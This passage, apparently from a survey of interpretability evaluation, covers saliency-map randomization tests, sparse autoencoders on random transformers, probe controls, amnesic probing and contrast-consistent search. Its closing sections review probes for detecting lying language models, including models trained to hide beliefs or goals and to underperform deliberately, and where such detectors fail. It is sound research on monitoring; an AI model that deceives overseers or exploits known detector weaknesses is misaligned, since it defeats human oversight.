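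Comparing the two versions is also harder than comparing two maps of one network, because the extra term changed the classifier itself. A classifier whose confidence drops easily will have a smaller deletion area even if its maps are no more faithful. Measuring the deletion area for a random order of removal in each version would have helped separate this effect from any gain in faithfulness.

The pituitary tumour results are especially hard to interpret from localization alone. Both versions classified more than 94% of these slices correctly, but the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour only 7.13% of the time with ordinary training and 12.67% with the extra term. These low pointing-game scores could mean that Grad-CAM misses the part of the tumour that the classifier uses, or that the classifier uses something else in the slice. Earlier work on this dataset makes the second explanation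 plausible, but the scores can't distinguish between the two.

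## Randomization tests on untrained networks

In a randomization test, researchers apply an interpretability method to a trained network and to an untrained one with random weights, which serves as the control, and compare the results. If the method describes both networks in much the same way, its description of the trained network probably depends little on what that network learned.

### Randomizing weights and labels

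Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two such tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remain. The researcher computes a saliency map for the same image before the first replacement and after each one. A map that depends on what the network learned should change along the way. A variant randomizes each layer separately, with the rest left intact, to see which layers the map depends on.

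In the second test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researcher then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a medical scan looks the same after training on random diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

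Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photos, randomizing its weights in 17 stages. They ran both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They compared maps with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. One used signed pixel scores and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in each map. To check that high values indicated real similarity, they compared saliency maps of 50 photos with random noise, and each measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

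### Which saliency methods changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. It also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its maps hardly changed even after all the learned weights had been replaced. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's, also failed.

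Adebayo and colleagues tested Guided Backprop on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The method's map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with random weights, so a radiologist couldn't use such a map to find out whether the network had learned anything about bones.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized several stages of Inception v3, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Gradient × input shows why, since it multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The black background of an MNIST digit therefore gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is. If the gradients are random, the signs within the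 digit become random too, but a map of the absolute values still shows the digit clearly.

Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM values on Inception v3 clustered with those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

### Why an edge map can look like an explanation

An edge detector, like the one Tomsett and colleagues used as a control, gives the same output even when the model's weights or the training labels change. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop.

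They explained the resemblance with a very simple network. It slides one 3-by-3 filter with weights w over a greyscale image, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

gradient(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), for k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a flat region the nearby ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an outline some are on and others off, and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows outlines even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they didn't prove it.

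A saliency map that traces edges is convincing because most of the outlines in a photo of a bird belong to the bird. Someone who already expects the network to use the beak and wings will see them marked and may take this as confirmation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports, however, that Integrated Gradients doesn't necessarily act as an edge detector and that results for images don't necessarily carry over to text.

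### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against ranking methods by how much their maps change, with the largest change first. They also ran a form of deletion test on three ImageNet classifiers, replacing the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although they had done worse in the randomization test.

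Part of their explanation is that noisy maps get good scores. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A low SSIM counts as a good result, so a map of random numbers does about as well as possible. The comparison with noise that Adebayo and colleagues used to calibrate their measures shows the same thing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

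The other part concerns the order of randomization. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still extract the features they learned. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photo, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If a random layer receives a strong and a weak group with the same number of activations, the strong ones ten times as large, and the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, then the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive. The regions of the image that produced the strong activations will therefore usually dominate the map even though the weights above them are random.

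Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network's behaviour changed only partly, a faithful map should also stay similar. A method could still score better on the randomization test by adding noise, which makes its maps change more.

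These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are weaker as a defence of Guided Backprop, because its maps stayed almost the same even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer, which left no learned features to preserve. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to compare methods that pass.

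### When the right map is the same for both networks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a randomization test because of the task. An MNIST picture is blank except for the digit, so a random network responds mainly to the digit, which is also what a correct map for a trained network should mark. The two networks' maps could then look alike even if the method described both correctly. Many ImageNet photos have a similar problem because they show a single object in the centre.

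Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided Backprop's maps for this network differed clearly from its maps for a random one. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify what was added and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

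They also placed pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backprop marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both pictures for a random network and for one that had not been fine-tuned. The plain gradient did the same, so these tasks gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backprop.

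Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it's enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what a network has learned. That doesn't make the method useful on the X-rays. Even if the correct maps for the trained and random networks were identical there, a radiologist who saw one of them still couldn't tell which network it came from. Yona and Greenfeld draw a different lesson, that existing methods may pass a carefully run test too easily for it to distinguish between them.

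The network's design can also affect the outcome. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that Guided Backprop's maps for one detector, Faster R-CNN, stayed more similar after full randomization because they contained a checkerboard artifact unrelated to the objects in the photo.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, collected these objections to the weight test and proposed two replacements. One of them, Smooth MPRT (Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test), averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomizes the network starting from the input. The averaging removes much of the noise that had helped gradient methods, and their similarity scores rose. The largest SSIM gap between methods fell only slightly, from about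 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes after the researcher randomizes the whole network:

score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the original map) / entropy of the original map

To get the entropy, the researcher sorts the map's scores into bins and calculates how evenly they are spread. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5 after randomization, the result is the relative increase, 0.25. A method that returned pure noise for both the trained and randomized networks would get about zero, so noise no longer gives it an advantage. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved all the high scores from a dog to the grass without changing their values, the result would still be zero.

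Researchers haven't settled on one version of the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the original test and treats a complete change in the maps as desirable, the standard that Binder and colleagues criticized. Most of its correlations were low, but randomizing one layer on its own left a correlation of 0.92.

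### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to language models. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text for each SAE. Each SAE's dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and the SAE could use 32 of them at once.

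They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Nothing learned yet: the original weights from before training |
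| Control | Trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of the input vector each time a token occurs |

The control is unusual because its weights are trained. It gives a word such as "cat" a different random vector each time, whereas in the random networks the word always starts from the same vector, even if that vector is random.

To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues picked 100 directions from each SAE. For each direction, a language model wrote an explanation, such as "adjectives describing size", based on the texts on which the direction was most active. Given the explanation and new texts with some tokens marked, the model then predicted whether the direction was active on the marked tokens. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

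For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations was also broadly similar in quality for the trained and random versions, and often much worse for the control. A further experiment suggests that the explanation scores don't reflect other differences either. On the model with 1 billion parameters, SAEs with tiny dictionaries and only four active directions reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their explanation scores stayed similar.

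Many directions from the random networks responded to a single word. One was active on "small", and another on "tasks", which the language model described as nouns referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs. That makes the direction sound like a concept, but the network may only have passed along the identity of the word. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a direction's activity across tokens:

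H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the direction's total activity that falls on token t. A direction that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four words has an entropy of log 4. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the random ones. Only the trained version of the largest model had directions that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

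The gap between the explanation scores of trained and random networks also narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. In another study they cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Chess may be a harder case for a random network because a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any one token.

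A random network may have interpretable directions because its input already has the structure that SAEs are trained to extract. Suppose the activations are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients z. Random layers could therefore preserve structure that comes from the text. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

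The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, has a title about the metrics, and its claim is narrower: high average scores don't by themselves show that an SAE has found features the network learned. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs on trained models may still capture more than SAEs on random ones. (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the SAEs themselves against random baselines, including SAEs with frozen random parts.)

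### Testing a score against many random networks

A single random network doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photos of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

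The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and counts how many of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network's score isn't significant if five or more of the random networks match it.

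The researchers tried this on probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment. In one, they trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A random network can still pass on which words a sentence contains, and the words alone say a lot about sentiment and grammar. So these results don't mean that BERT's other layers lack the information. They mean that a comparison with guessing gives the network credit for information already present in the input. (Control tasks for probes address a related problem by changing the labels.)

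In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, keeping the trained token vectors and randomizing only the layers above them. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the trained layers add something, although much of the geographical information was already in the token vectors.

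The choice of random network therefore determines what a significant result means. If the researcher randomizes everything, the trained network might score better entirely because of its trained token vectors. If the random network keeps those token vectors, a better score has to come from the layers above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing a single block or using a partly trained network, and recommends that researchers say which comparison they chose.

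### What failing and passing mean

Failing a randomization test counts against a method. If the method gives the same output for a trained network and a fully random one, that output can't show what the trained network learned on that task. Before rejecting the method, a researcher should check whether randomization changed the network's behaviour, and whether correct descriptions of the two networks should differ. When a score fails to separate the networks, as with the explanation scores for SAEs, the problem may be the score rather than the method.

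Passing the weight test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists the test as a measure of fidelity, but a method can pass without being faithful. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the noise as a saliency map. Changing any weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass, even though its maps don't show which pixels mattered.

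Passing the test shows only that a method's output depends on the weights, so it can't settle which explanation is right when several fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. Both circuits could easily beat those found in random networks, but each leaves out a component that is enough to produce the output by itself.

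## Probe accuracy as evidence of what a model represents

The probes on random versions of BERT showed that a probe can score well by picking up information already in the input text. High accuracy can also come from the probe's own training.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labeled examples through a network, saves one layer's activation for each, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a score for each class,

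scores = Ah + b

where h is the activation and the probe learns A and b. It predicts the class with the highest score. A multilayer probe puts one or more hidden layers in between, so it can learn more complicated rules. The researcher then reports the probe's accuracy on examples that it didn't see in training.

Held-out accuracy is direct evidence that the property can be decoded from that layer. Researchers often also claim that the network represents the property, meaning that its own computation has encoded the property in a form that later layers could easily read. They may also claim that the network uses it to produce its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer represents or computes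 it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

Even decodability is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict what type of event will come later in a story it is writing. In all four models, probes beat a baseline that used only how common each type was, for at least the next four events. But their advantage over classifiers trained on embeddings of the text so far was significant only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore come from information in the text already written.

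### Control tasks and selectivity

If an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They started from part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, then every "dog" in the data has that tag. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. The measure is

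selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize arbitrary tags for most of the words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo has organized words by part of speech. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout,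 the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can read each word's identity more easily from the first layer and uses it as a shortcut to the part-of-speech tag. On an untrained layer placed over ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. The trained second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than this, so judging by accuracy alone, it would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

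*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe just memorizes each word's tag. Selectivity measured this way tests for only one shortcut, word identity, and other tasks have other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average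 gain in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, which is good evidence that the probes detected more than position.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe learns the labels, as well as how accurate it ends up. In one version, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total number of bits is

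L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible tags. A probe that learns quickly soon makes confident, correct predictions, which cost few bits. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was actually more accurate on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%. The real tags still had the shorter code, 173 kilobits against 302. Description length doesn't depend as much as accuracy on the size of the probe, but it still measures how easily a probe can extract a property and not whether the network uses it.

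### Properties that a network encodes but doesn't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where a chosen property couldn't help. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For one version of the task, the researchers kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so tense couldn't help predict the answer. They trained a comparison network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both networks for the tense of new sentences. For one network design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the comparison network. Guessing would give 50%.

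Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance for a property the networks had no reason to learn. In an artificial version, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

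These were small, pre-transformer networks, and the researchers knew in advance that the property was useless. For an ordinary network, researchers have to intervene to find out whether a property is useful. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the activations and check whether the network gets worse at its task. To remove it, they train a linear probe, delete the directions the probe uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

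They tested BERT's ability to predict the words of a sentence. The words weren't masked, so BERT started with an accuracy of about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
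| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the more common label. But removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, or for other tasks. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is too few to say much about the relationship in general.

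The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment. With the original removal method, removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.9%. The drop therefore isn't evidence that BERT was using parts of speech.

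They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for all the others. This took only 45 directions for the fine-grained tags. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when random directions were removed. With a third method, LEACE, accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random removal. So BERT seems to rely on part of speech, or on something correlated with it, but much less than the original figures suggest.

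### Contrast-consistent search

Ordinary probes need labels, which limits them to questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its output is false.

CCS starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and collects the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" copies and the average "No" activation from all the "No" copies, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was added. The probe learns to give each copy a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ for the "No" copy, training minimizes the average of

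[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features of a language model are likely to share it.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" validated its method, CCS, by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2% right, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The paper also checked whether CCS was merely tracking the model's output. With wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This seemed to be what a method for finding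 hidden knowledge should do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the training loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "cats", a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it is absent. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so the loss is as low as possible, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express them, or training might not find them.

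Training a probe with contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find a feature unrelated to the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to the language model Chinchilla and used CCS to classify them as positive or negative. CCS did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. Which feature a probe learned depended on its random starting values. Two standard methods for finding the main patterns in data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also found the added word instead of the sentiment.

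Real prompts don't end with "Banana", so another test used a more natural prompt. It described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of each one. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, although it may have learned something simpler, such as whether the answer added to the prompt matched the word Alice used. A further test never stated her opinion of the text being classified. The prompt only showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

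A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still decodable. CCS had learned whichever feature was most prominent, which on the original datasets was usually close to the truth. It was accurate on those datasets, but researchers couldn't tell from that accuracy whether it was finding what the model knows or just the most prominent feature. The test with misleading examples ruled out only the possibility that CCS was copying the model's output. Burns had suggested that a model would have few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups would help a model predict text from the internet.

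### Probes for lying under distribution shift

Many recent probes are meant to detect when a language model is lying. In a common method from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and follow each instruction with the same factual statement. They then train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The probe generalized well to transcripts where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, with an AUROC above 0.96.

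In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on ten deception datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 where the model was told to deceive, but 0.374 on MASK known facts, where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. Across 2,000 probes trained with different settings, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. If the probes were detecting a single representation of deception, we wouldn't expect the wording to matter so much. Other researchers found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect whether the model is stating facts or making things up.

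A test on new data is only useful if the new data changes whatever the probe might be using as a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie probe that transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000 each time. But the prompts for honest and false answers followed the same templates in all three subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the templates.

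Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, varies the kind of lie as well as the topic. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the benchmark's seven datasets. The table gives the AUROC for a linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small.

| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on half of this dataset |
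|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because those probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. Still, it shows that lies and honest replies are separable in every dataset. An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, which means that the probe usually ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would work well on this dataset, but without labeled lies nobody would know to do that. (Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on ordinary activations.)

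*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what probes track in the hardest of these datasets, where a model denies knowing something hazardous that it does know. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A high score on this dataset therefore isn't good evidence of lie detection either.

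To remove this shortcut, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They then tested directions computed from the difference between the model's activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. Some of these directions had done well on the full dataset, but with the wording held fixed, the main ones scored no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions often do. The main directions were borderline on Gemma, and one was clearly better than random on Mistral.

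They also built a direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and compared the average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The two sets of questions were easy to tell apart from their text alone, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. A second set of more closely matched questions gave a direction that also met the criteria they had fixed in advance.

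When a probe fails to flag a statement labeled as a lie, the label may be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may produce it as a reflex. They found little evidence that most existing models trained to lie hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. They also found labeling errors in the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous topics. So they trained 13 new models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

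Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, one of which is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. On models instructed to lie, the other three had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the new models, the Apollo probe and a detector that uses the model's output probabilities fell to about 0.5, and a probe that Cooney and colleagues designed themselves got 0.65. The detector that reads the reasoning got 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. This selection is hard to avoid. To verify that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already catch.

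### Probes as detectors

Someone who only wants a warning of possible misbehaviour doesn't need to know whether the network uses the property, or even whether the probe tracks lying specifically. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. A probe that detects general misbehaviour could be good enough for the weak hope.

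*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can detect a behavior without describing the network that produced it. The researchers recorded Gemini agents at work, replayed the recordings through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on the Gemini recordings. It can't have read Gemini's internal state, because it used only GLM-4.7-Flash's activations, but it could still help an auditor decide which recordings to check.

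A high AUROC isn't enough for a detector, though, because detection also depends on the threshold. The *AgentDecept* probe caught 56.8% of the falsified recordings with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. The threshold can also be set incorrectly. Apollo's researchers had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

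*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on eight models trained to pursue hidden goals. After each reply, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations. Their main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 40% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If an auditor applied such a probe to 10,000 replies, including 100 lies, it would catch 40 lies and also flag 198 honest replies, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That might be acceptable if a person can check every flagged reply, but not if a company plans to shut down any model that the probe flags.

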